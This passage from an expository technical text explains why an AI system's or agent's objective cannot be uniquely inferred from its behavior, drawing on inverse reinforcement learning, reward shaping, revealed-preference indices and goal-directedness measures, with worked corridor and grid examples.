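An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best, but not by how much. If it chooses at random in a known way, the frequencies of its choices supply the missing amounts. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

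Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the agent's usual policy. V(s) is the value of being in state s, and it also makes the action probabilities in that state add up to 1. The noise level λ controls how often the agent takes worse actions.

Two different agents satisfy these equations. Economists usually imagine one that always takes the best action, but whose reward for each action includes a random amount the observer can't see. In machine learning, the agent instead earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if the hidden amounts follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution and the bonus has the matching size, no observer can distinguish the two agents using any record of their states and actions. The source of the randomness therefore also stays undetermined.

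To find the rewards that fit, take the logarithm of the first equation, substitute the second, and rearrange:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

The observer knows the policy, and hence the first term, but not the value function v. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function of the state can serve as v. Suppose we choose some v and use the formula to define the reward. If v were the value function for this reward, Q(s, a) would equal λ log π(a | s) + v(s), and the resulting policy would be the observed one. Since that policy's probabilities add up to 1, v satisfies the equations that define the value function. Those equations have only one solution, so v is the value function for this reward.

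For example, suppose an agent in the corridor steps right 90 percent of the time from every square, with λ at 1. If v is zero everywhere, the formula gives a reward of −0.11 for each step right and −2.30 for each step left. The reward then depends only on the direction of the step, not on the coin or either end. Now let v be 8.30 on square 2, 9.11 on square 3 and 10 on square 4. The formula then gives about 9.9 for reaching the right end and 6.0 for reaching the left end. The other steps right earn nothing, and the other steps left earn −0.5 from square 4 and −0.7 from square 3. Both rewards produce exactly the same behavior, even though an agent with the first never looks ahead while an agent with the second is walking towards a large reward. Cao and colleagues note that many methods effectively assume a constant v, and so treat the agent as shortsighted.

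With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to determine. The policy gives k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or n(k − 1) in all, which leaves n numbers free. The corridor in training has six rewards and three independent probabilities, so three numbers remain free.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't distinguish between objectives that produce the same behavior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It proves that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observed trajectories, but this error ignores differences in the weights that leave behavior unchanged.

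The formula also produces a fitting reward for every policy that gives each action some chance, so if the observer allows any reward, no such policy can refute the Boltzmann model. This holds for any discount factor β. Economists have known since 1994 that behavior alone does not determine the discount factor, a result that *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) attributes to John Rust. Restricting the rewards can help, but the conclusions may then depend on β. For the agent that always walks left to the coin, w, the coin's share of the total weight, must be at least 0.55 if β is 0.9, as assumed earlier, and at least 0.8 if β is 0.5.

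### Potential shaping

The free function v is closely related to a technique for training agents. Designers often want to add small rewards along the way, to help an agent learn, without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to do this safely. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

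$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \beta\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose an agent starts in state A and can go either to B or directly to C, where the episode ends. From B it can go on to C or back to A. Going directly from A to C gives a reward of 0.5, going from B to C gives 1, and the other steps give 0. With a discount factor β of 0.9, the route through B earns 0.9, which is 0.4 more than the direct route. Let the potentials be 2 at A, 10 at B and 0 at C.

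| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 7 |
| B to C | 1 | −9 |
| A to C | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −8.2 |

With the shaped reward, the route through B is worth 7 − 0.9 × 9, or −1.1, and the direct route is worth −1.5. Both are 2 lower than before, so the difference is still 0.4. The agent can't increase its total reward by going to B repeatedly to collect the 7, because returning to A gives a reward of −8.2, or −7.38 after discounting. In general, the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every route.

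Under the original reward, B is just a stop on the way to C, but someone who saw only the shaped reward would probably conclude that the agent's objective is to reach B and avoid C.

Any two rewards that fit the same Boltzmann policy differ by potential shaping, where the potential Φ is the difference between their value functions. More rewards fit if the agent always takes the best action. The observer can choose any value function, set the rewards for the best actions to match it, and make the other actions worse by any amount.

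A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right end both fit the behavior only because training leaves out half of the states. Shaping does not explain this ambiguity, because it never changes which policy is best.

### What other data leave open

An observer may have other evidence about a reward besides a policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for several kinds of data, which changes to the reward an observer could not detect even with an unlimited amount. In the main results below, a trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is any part of one.

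| Data | Changes to the reward that make no difference |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Trajectories of an agent that takes only best actions | As above, plus almost any change in states it never visits |
| A Boltzmann policy | Shaping; redistribution among chance outcomes |
| The total reward of each trajectory | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start |
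| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None |
| Preferences among gambles over trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; multiplying by a positive number |

(The last four rows leave out changes to rewards for steps that can't happen, or that the agent can't reach.)

Reward can be redistributed when an action has more than one possible outcome and the reward can depend on which one occurs. For instance, a lever might open one of two doors with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either door gives the same average as a reward of 100 for the first door and −98 for the second, so the value of pulling the lever and the policy are the same in both cases.

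An observer can learn more from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones. If a judge always prefers the better of two fragments, the observer learns only their order. If the judge makes mistakes in the way the Boltzmann model describes, the observer can also use the error rate to work out how far apart the fragments are. At one standard noise level, picking the better fragment 73 percent of the time means that the total rewards differ by 1. This inference requires knowing the form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues point out that their results assume the data come from the process the observer has in mind.

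A developer can easily get comparisons from a language model by asking which of two outcomes it prefers, but its answers may not match what it pursues when it acts.

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward. If the aim is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, Skalse and colleagues find that nearly all of these kinds of data are good enough. The exception is perfect comparisons, because they don't determine how to trade off risks. Knowing that A is better than B, and B better than C, does not settle whether B is better than an even chance of A or C.

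In a different environment, the same ambiguity can ruin the result. If someone repairs the lever so that it always opens the second door, the two rewards that agreed before now give 1 and −98. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the effects of an action change, a reward that fitted perfectly in the old environment can have any average value in the new one. Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action. Combining different kinds of data could help, but most kinds leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, and they expect more from combining data from several environments.

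### Predictions that do not need the reward

Economists care about this problem because they often need to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been so high and varied so little that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Researchers estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on gasoline could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A developer has a similar problem when trying to predict how an AI system will act in a new situation.

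Such predictions don't always require a unique reward. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, study the economists' version of the Boltzmann model and find conditions under which all the fitting rewards make the same prediction. In a simple case, an observer of the three-state problem knows that the reward for the direct route from A to C will rise by 0.6. Under the original reward, the direct route is then worth 1.1 and the route through B is worth 0.9. Under the shaped reward, they are worth −0.9 and −1.1. The direct route is better by 0.2 under both.

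The same is true of any known amount added to the rewards. Two rewards that differ only by shaping before the addition still differ only by shaping after it. Removing one of the agent's options is safe for the same reason. But this works only because the observer can tell from a Boltzmann chooser's frequencies how much better one option is than another. If the agent always took the best route, the observer would know that the route through B was better, but not whether a bonus of 0.6 would change that.

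A change in what the actions do is more dangerous. Suppose the path from A to B now leads to C instead, and the observer assumes that each action still earns the reward listed in the table. Under the original reward, the changed path earns 0 and the direct route earns 0.5, so the observer would predict the direct route. Under the shaped reward, the changed path earns 7 and the direct route earns −1.5, so the observer would predict the changed path. The predictions differ even though both rewards fitted the agent's earlier behavior equally well.

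*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, concludes that behavior in these models determines only a narrow set of predictions exactly. For the rest, the paper computes the range of answers allowed by the rewards that fit the behavior. An earlier version, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, shows that when the outcome of interest is a single number, such as an average change in welfare, the possible answers form an interval.

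The corridor example includes both sorts of prediction. Suppose an agent has walked left to the coin from all three squares, so its w is between 0.55 and 1, and the developer then adds a sixth square at the right end. From square 3, the coin is two steps away and the right end is three, and an agent with any w in that range would go left. From square 5, the coin is four steps away and the right end is one. An agent with a w of 0.56 would go right, and one with a w of 0.6 would go left. If the agent's objective stays the same in the longer corridor, the developer can predict its choice from square 3 without knowing its exact w, but not its choice from square 5.

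### Limiting the harm from what remains

When the objectives that fit the behavior differ in an important way, the observer can collect more data, add assumptions, or act in a way that accounts for the difference. Recent work has made progress on the last two.

A common assumption is that simpler objectives are more likely. Shehab and colleagues apply it to rewards that can change over time, which are even more ambiguous because the reward function can differ at every time step. They look for the fitting reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, covering as much of the behavior as a single reward can explain before switching to another. Even if simpler objectives are not more likely, the number of switches is informative. If the algorithm needs two, every explanation of that form needs at least two, so the system did not have one constant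 reward throughout. But when several constant rewards fit, as in the corridor, counting switches does not distinguish between them.

Another approach is to average over the rewards that fit the behavior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this requires limits on the size of the rewards, because the set is otherwise unbounded and has no average. The usual choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favors some policies before anyone has observed the agent.

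The corridor shows how large the bias can be. Suppose only the two ends have rewards, each equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Then always stepping right is optimal for about 35 percent of the possible rewards, but leaving by the nearer end is optimal for only about 5 percent. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by choosing limits that give every policy the same starting weight, and then find a formula for the average of the rewards that fit the behavior.

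This is a reasonable way to choose an action when there is no other information, but it can predict a trained network's behavior poorly, because training doesn't make all policies equally likely. The average may also be unlike nearly all the objectives it summarizes. For example, if every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is one half. With the coin on the left, an agent with that w would have no preference about which way to go from square 3, whereas an agent with any other w would prefer one direction.

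A developer worried about accidents may prefer to consider the worst case. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the answer that minimizes the largest possible error across all the rewards that fit the evidence. They illustrate this with a simulated road on which a person, Alice, passes balls, squares and triangles that she values differently. The algorithm must estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left, using only six pieces of evidence, some demonstrations and some comparisons. The true answer is 0.39.

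The rewards that fit this evidence give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so the evidence is not enough to tell which way of driving Alice prefers, and an observer who saw only a single best-fitting reward would not know this.

The same calculation works for the trained corridor agent. Suppose the coin is now on the left, and the developer wants to know how much more the agent would gain by walking left from square 3 than by walking right. The difference is 0.9(2w − 1), which could be anything from −0.9 to 0.9 because every w from 0 to 1 fits the training behavior. Estimating 0 minimizes the worst-case error, which is 0.9. More observations with the coin on the right would not reduce that error.

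## How is a candidate objective scored when behavior is noisy?

An exact test rejects a candidate objective if the system makes even one error in pursuing it. Suppose an agent in the corridor pursues the coin but takes a wrong step one time in a hundred. It has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and less than a 1 percent chance of completing 500. With enough data, an exact test would reject the agent's real objective. Researchers therefore score each candidate by how closely it fits the behavior, and the choice of score can change which candidate ranks first.

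### Wasted money and discarded purchases

Economists often measure errors in money. In the earlier violation of GARP (the rule against loops in revealed preferences), a system spent 9 on each of two bundles when the other bundle would have cost only 6. Afriat's efficiency index, or CCEI, makes it harder for a purchase to reveal a preference. Buying x_t now counts as preferring it to x_s only if x_s would have cost no more than a fraction e of the money spent:

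$$p_t \cdot x_s \;\le\; e \; p_t \cdot x_t$$

The index is the largest e, from 0 to 1, at which the forbidden loops disappear. In the example, the loop remains as long as 6 is less than 9e, so the index is 6/9, or about 0.67. The system behaved roughly like a consistent buyer who wasted up to a third of the budget.

Bronars's comparison with random choices applies here again. A system that picked random points on those two budget lines would score at least 0.9 about 93 percent of the time, so a score of 0.9 would be no evidence of optimizing. It would score 0.67 or less one time in 81, so the system in the example is unusually inconsistent even compared with random choice.

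The index measures the worst loop, not the number of loops, so a system that made 99 sensible purchases and one absurd one could also score 0.67. Houtman and Maks proposed counting the fewest observations one must drop to make the rest consistent. That is one out of two in the example, and might be one out of 100 for the system with a single lapse. But a wasted penny counts the same as a wasted third of the budget, and finding the smallest set to drop can take a lot of computing because each purchase may belong to several loops. A developer may find the list of dropped observations more useful than the count. If they all came from one kind of prompt, the system may have a different objective for those prompts.

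Alternatively, the purchases may have been consistent and the records wrong. The loop disappears if the bundle recorded as (4, 1) was really about (3.4, 0.7) and the one recorded as (1, 4) was really about (1.6, 4.3). These corrections have a total squared change of 0.9, the smallest that removes the loop. If recording errors are typically about 0.5 units, errors in the four recorded quantities would produce a total of about 1, so bad records could easily explain the loop. If errors are typically about 0.1, the expected total is only 0.04, which is too small to explain it. Developers usually have exact logs of a model's outputs, so this explanation applies less often to a learned optimizer. The same calculation could still apply to a robot whose motors carry out its choices imprecisely.

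### Shortfall and distance

In other optimization problems, the observer can measure how far a choice's score falls below the best score, or how far the choice itself is from the best choice. One gap can be small when the other is large. In the earlier linear program, with limits x + 2y ≤ 8 and 3x + y ≤ 9, the best choice under the candidate objective x + 1.9y is (2, 3), which scores 7.7. A system that chose (0, 4) would score 7.6, only 0.1 less, but its choice would be 2.24 units from the best one.

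Researchers call the shortfall the suboptimality loss. For linear objectives, finding the candidate with the smallest total shortfall is itself a linear program, provided the observer again excludes the all-zero objective. The distance is much harder to minimize because it can jump when a small change in the candidate moves the best choice to another corner.

But the easier measure can converge on the wrong answer. Suppose a system sells its output at a price of 1 per unit and pays cx²/2 to produce x units, so its best output is 1/c. The true value of c is 1, but random errors put the output 0.75 above or below the best level, with equal probability. For a candidate value of c, the average shortfall in profit is

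$$\frac{1}{2c} - 1 + 0.78\,c$$

The average shortfall is 0.28 at the true value, c = 1, but 0.25 at c = 0.8. An observer who minimized it would settle on 0.8 however many outputs they recorded, because a lower c assigns a smaller shortfall to errors of the same size. Minimizing the average squared distance between the outputs and 1/c gives the correct value of c, because the errors cancel out and the average output is 1.

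In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2018) studied estimates that minimize the squared distance between observed and predicted behavior. They proved that, for convex problems, these estimates converge on the true objective if the errors average zero, the true objective is among the candidates, and the observed problems vary enough to tell the candidates apart. They also proved that computing the estimates is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

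Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2018) also used the shortfall in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, but aimed for a different guarantee. Their method picks the candidate with the lowest worst-case average loss across all data sources similar to the observed sample. With high probability, this gives an upper bound on the candidate's average loss for new decisions from the same source, even if the true objective is not among the candidates. That is useful for prediction, but a candidate can have a low loss without being the system's objective.

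### Which errors are likely?

For sequences of decisions, researchers usually score a candidate by the probability it gives to the observed actions, which requires a model of how the agent makes errors. Under Boltzmann choice, the probability of a mistake falls rapidly as the mistake gets worse. Under the main alternative, ε-greedy choice, the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks another action at random, however bad it is.

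For example, an agent might face two decisions, one where a mistake lowers its objective by 0.1 and one where a mistake lowers it by 1. With a noise level of 0.25, a Boltzmann chooser gets the first decision wrong 40 percent of the time and the second only 2 percent. An ε-greedy chooser gets both wrong equally often. If an observer applied the Boltzmann model to a system that errs 10 percent of the time however much a mistake matters, they would conclude that both decisions mattered equally to it.

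Language models usually pick each piece of text at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with an internal score. This has the same mathematical form as the Boltzmann model, but the score of a possible continuation need not track how much that continuation would advance an objective.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a candidate objective by how much better it predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. A system might pursue the objective well or badly, so they compare its behavior with Boltzmann policies ranging from random to optimal. Each is the most random policy that achieves its level of expected utility, so using it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond its objective and competence.

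For a candidate utility U and a policy π that chooses among k actions at each step, their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\rho \; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\rho(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\Big)\Big]$$

Here π_ρ is the Boltzmann policy for U, and ρ is the inverse of the noise level, so a higher ρ means fewer mistakes. The first logarithm measures how well that policy predicts the system's action, and the second measures how well a random guess does.

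In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese on its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The candidate utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction comes from a Boltzmann policy that also moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

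To find the best ρ, the algorithm starts with a guess and computes the matching Boltzmann policy by working backwards from the last decision. It then compares that policy's expected utility with the system's, raising ρ if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse. At ρ = 0 the model mouse earns 0 on average while the real one earns 0.6, so ρ rises until both earn 0.6. This always finds the best ρ, because the fit has only one peak.

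If the observer has no candidate in mind, the algorithm can search for one by adjusting a neural network that represents the utility function. This search can miss the best utility function, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the best possible score.

Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because the best ρ halves. Reversing the utility's sign doesn't change the score either. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 percent of the time would also score 0.19, but with a negative ρ, so the observer needs to check the sign of ρ before deciding that a system pursues something.

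### Why the true objective can lose

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row. 30 percent of the time, wind blows the agent an extra square up. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment varied the goal's width from one to four squares and scored an optimal policy for each version. It compared the true reward with the best utility function a neural network could find.

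| Squares in the goal | Score of the true reward | Score of the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies are optimal, but the true reward scores much lower when the goal is wider. More policies do well with a wider goal, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying to. The optimal policy also heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path more precisely, and so gets a higher score. (With a one-square goal, the search found nothing as good as the true reward, so it must have missed at least one better candidate.)

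A simpler example shows the same effect. Suppose there are four doors, with cheese behind two of them, and a mouse always opens the first of those two. If its objective is cheese, it has no reason to prefer either door, so the best prediction is a 50 percent chance of each, which scores log 4 − log 2, or 0.69. The objective "open that door" predicts its behavior perfectly and scores log 4, or 1.39. To tell the two objectives apart, the observer would need to remove the cheese from that door and see what the mouse does.

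The measure also favors means over ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, and any utility function over each is allowed, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. In the earlier example of a lamp that lights only when an agent presses a button, an agent that wanted light would score at least as high for button presses as for light. A high score is therefore good evidence that a candidate predicts the behavior, but the highest-scoring candidate need not be the internal objective.

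Another CliffWorld experiment shows how much the score depends on the noise model. When MacDermott and colleagues made an ε-greedy agent take random actions 10 percent of the time, the true reward scored only 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy with a one-square goal. A likely reason is that some random steps near a cliff lose a lot of reward, and a competent Boltzmann agent would almost never take them. The fit can account for those steps only by modeling the agent as incompetent everywhere. The best utility found still scored 26.1, perhaps because the network could fit values under which the random steps lost little. With random actions half of the time, the two scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9.

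Using a language model's text itself as the target would reveal almost nothing about the model's objective. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the class of utility functions is flexible enough, which is the same problem as with the bottle cap's objective. The problem remains when the policy is random, because an observer can set the utility of each text to the logarithm of its probability, and the Boltzmann policy with ρ = 1 will then match the model perfectly. The score would measure only how predictable the text is. A more informative target would be something the text affects, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a user changes their mind.

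### Two rival measures

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a system is easier to describe by its goal or by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. They call a system with the first kind of description an agent and one with the second kind a device. Starting from even odds, they compute

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where M_g is the probability of the behavior averaged over possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over possible rules. In their grid, an agent pursues one of four colored balloons, with an unknown rate of ε-greedy errors. A device reacts only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it.

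Suppose a system facing up takes a shortest path to the red balloon by moving five squares up and then five squares right. For the first five steps, up and right are equally good, so a red-seeking agent would choose this sequence with probability 1/32. Averaging over all error rates divides this by 11, and giving the four possible goals equal chances divides it by 4, which leaves about 0.0007. Under the device model, the probability is only about 0.000025, because the system turned right when nothing in front of it had changed. The odds in favor of an agent are therefore about 29 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. A system that followed the walls would match a short table of reactions and fit none of the balloons well.

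This test does not detect whether a system uses search. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting."

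In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare two ways of producing a policy. The first draws a random reward function and finds an optimal or nearly optimal policy for it, and the second draws a policy at random. Their score is the probability that the first method produces the observed policy, divided by the probability that the second does.

In the corridor with the coin fixed on the right, "always step right" is one of eight fixed policies and, as noted earlier, is optimal for about 35 percent of random rewards at the two ends, which gives a ratio of 2.8. The policy that leaves by the nearer end and steps left from the middle is optimal for only about 2.4 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.19, even though an agent that valued both ends almost equally would follow it. The ratio therefore depends heavily on which rewards the observer expects.

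In larger problems, Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If it gives probability p to the first kind, the ratio is p/(1 − p). They generated 10,000 random decision problems with ten states and four actions, and found that the most informative feature was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state. They also tried a looser version on Llama 2, a 2023 language model, where a classifier could tell whether fine-tuning had scored every piece of text or only a few. But that classifier used the model's activations rather than its outputs, and detecting sparse training signals is far from detecting that a model pursues a goal.

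### Is there anything objective to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be objective. A mouse that seems to want cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer can always split a goal more finely. The formal model also has to leave things out. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. The paper concludes that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

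The best reply is to accept most of this. Earlier the same year, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial, and that several interpretations can fit equally well. They regard this as a strength, since treating something as an agent is a choice the observer makes. But once the observer has fixed the environment, the target and the candidates, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same score. Some of the finer distinctions also lead to different predictions. For example, if the mouse ignores a replacement piece of cheese, it did not want just any cheese.

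Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using these measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions. Their argument is a good reason not to report a goal-directedness score as though it were a physical measurement like temperature. It is a weaker objection to comparing specific candidates, which is what a developer usually needs to do. For a learned optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it, there is also a fact about which objective its search uses, whether or not researchers can identify that objective from a behavioral score.

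### When the noise model is slightly wrong

An observer who assumes the wrong noise level can still rank policies correctly. For example, assuming twice the real noise level doubles every inferred reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for the Boltzmann model, a wrong noise level is the only kind of mistake that always keeps the ranking exactly right.

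A small mistake about the discount factor can be much worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0 means the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, 1 means it ranks them in the opposite order, and a value near 0.5 means the two rewards are roughly unrelated. They prove that if the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

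The earlier choice between going from A to C directly and going through B shows why. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route through B was better by 0.4 under both the original and the shaped reward. At 0.95, it is better by 0.45 under the original reward but worse by 0.05 under the shaped one. So if the agent discounts at 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.95, the observer can't tell from the agent's behavior which ranking is right. Larger shaping terms make smaller mistakes matter, so with a potential of 1,000 at B and zero elsewhere, assuming 0.901 would be enough to reverse the ranking.

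Skalse and Abate prove the same when the observer is mistaken about how the environment works. Two rewards can have the same average under the real odds but very different averages under the odds the observer assumes, as in the earlier example of the lever that opened one of two doors.

Even with the right model, a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. An agent that steps right 50.1 percent of the time may have the opposite preference from one that does so 49.9 percent of the time, and telling them apart reliably would take about a million trials. Skalse and Abate prove that trying to rule out very weak preferences by requiring every reward function to have the same overall size does not restore the guarantee.

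Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also begin with a bad case. When actions are continuous, they can take any dataset and construct a demonstrator who is extremely close to the assumed model, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset, which would be a strange coincidence in practice. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

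$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ* denotes the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. The term on the right measures how much the demonstrator's real policy π* differs from the assumed one π̃, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. A better model of the demonstrator therefore gives a tighter bound on the error. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. The condition roughly requires that once increasing a reward has made an action less attractive, increasing it further never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

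Their experiments are consistent with the hopeful result. In small grids, they simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often they would slip or who cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they built a demonstrator from how ten people played, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model got closer to the demonstrator's behavior, and small modeling errors did not cause large errors in the reward.

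The two sets of results differ mainly in how much the observer already knows. Hong and colleagues had to infer a single number each time, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, and they assumed the data were enough to determine it. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, including one with enormous positive and negative rewards that cancel out. They object that the assumption of a unique answer usually fails, and that a small numerical error in a reward can still reverse its ranking of policies. They accept that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their own negative results.

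A developer deciding whether the objective is the coin or the right end is in a situation closer to the one Hong and colleagues studied, as long as the real objective is one of those two or a mixture of them. If it might be something else, the pessimistic results are more relevant.

Inference also depends on assuming the right kind of error. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann choice. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid, a shortsighted agent could see only the nearer of two rewards and went to it. An observer who assumed Boltzmann choice would conclude that the farther reward was not worth much more to the agent, when the agent had never looked that far ahead.

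## Can an optimizer's mistakes be told apart from its aims?

An observer can't tell an optimizer's mistakes from its aims by behavior alone, because any behavior fits any objective if the observer can assume the right mistakes. Scores for noisy behavior avoid this problem by fixing a model of random error in advance, but many errors are systematic. An agent in the corridor might fail to see a coin on its left every time, and so behave as if it didn't care about the coin.

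### Any objective can explain any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the agent's skills, biases and blind spots. The policy π is the joint product of the two:

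$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer who knows an agent's whole policy π still has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Knowing the policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Watching the agent in more environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains when the agent is known to act optimally, but it doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner can also return whatever the agent does in those environments.

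Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. For an agent that always steps right, they are:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "always step right" for every reward function | 0 for everything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step right, 0 for each step left |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step right, 0 for each step left |

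The reward in the greedy pair failed earlier for an agent that looks ahead, but a greedy planner doesn't look ahead, so it steps right. The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward, which leaves the behavior unchanged, and the same reversal works for any other pair. For example, an agent that skillfully pursues the coin acts exactly like one that hates the coin and always does the worst thing for itself.

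Two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy make the same predictions while the agent stays the same, but their predictions can differ if somebody changes the planner. Suppose the coin is on square 1 and the agent walks away from it to the right end. The agent may be pursuing the right end, or it may be pursuing the coin but failing to see it. If the developer improves its vision, it will keep ignoring the coin in the first case and start fetching it in the second. The reversed pair is most dangerous to someone who wants to train another machine on the inferred reward, because that machine would avoid coins.

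### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

These pairs of planner and reward function look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Adding a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function turns any pair that fits into a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs are barely longer than that program, because each is the policy plus a little extra code. For illustration, suppose the shortest program for the policy takes 10,000 bits, and the instruction and the extra code take 10 bits each. Then every pair that fits takes at least 9,990 bits, and a degenerate pair takes at most 10,010.

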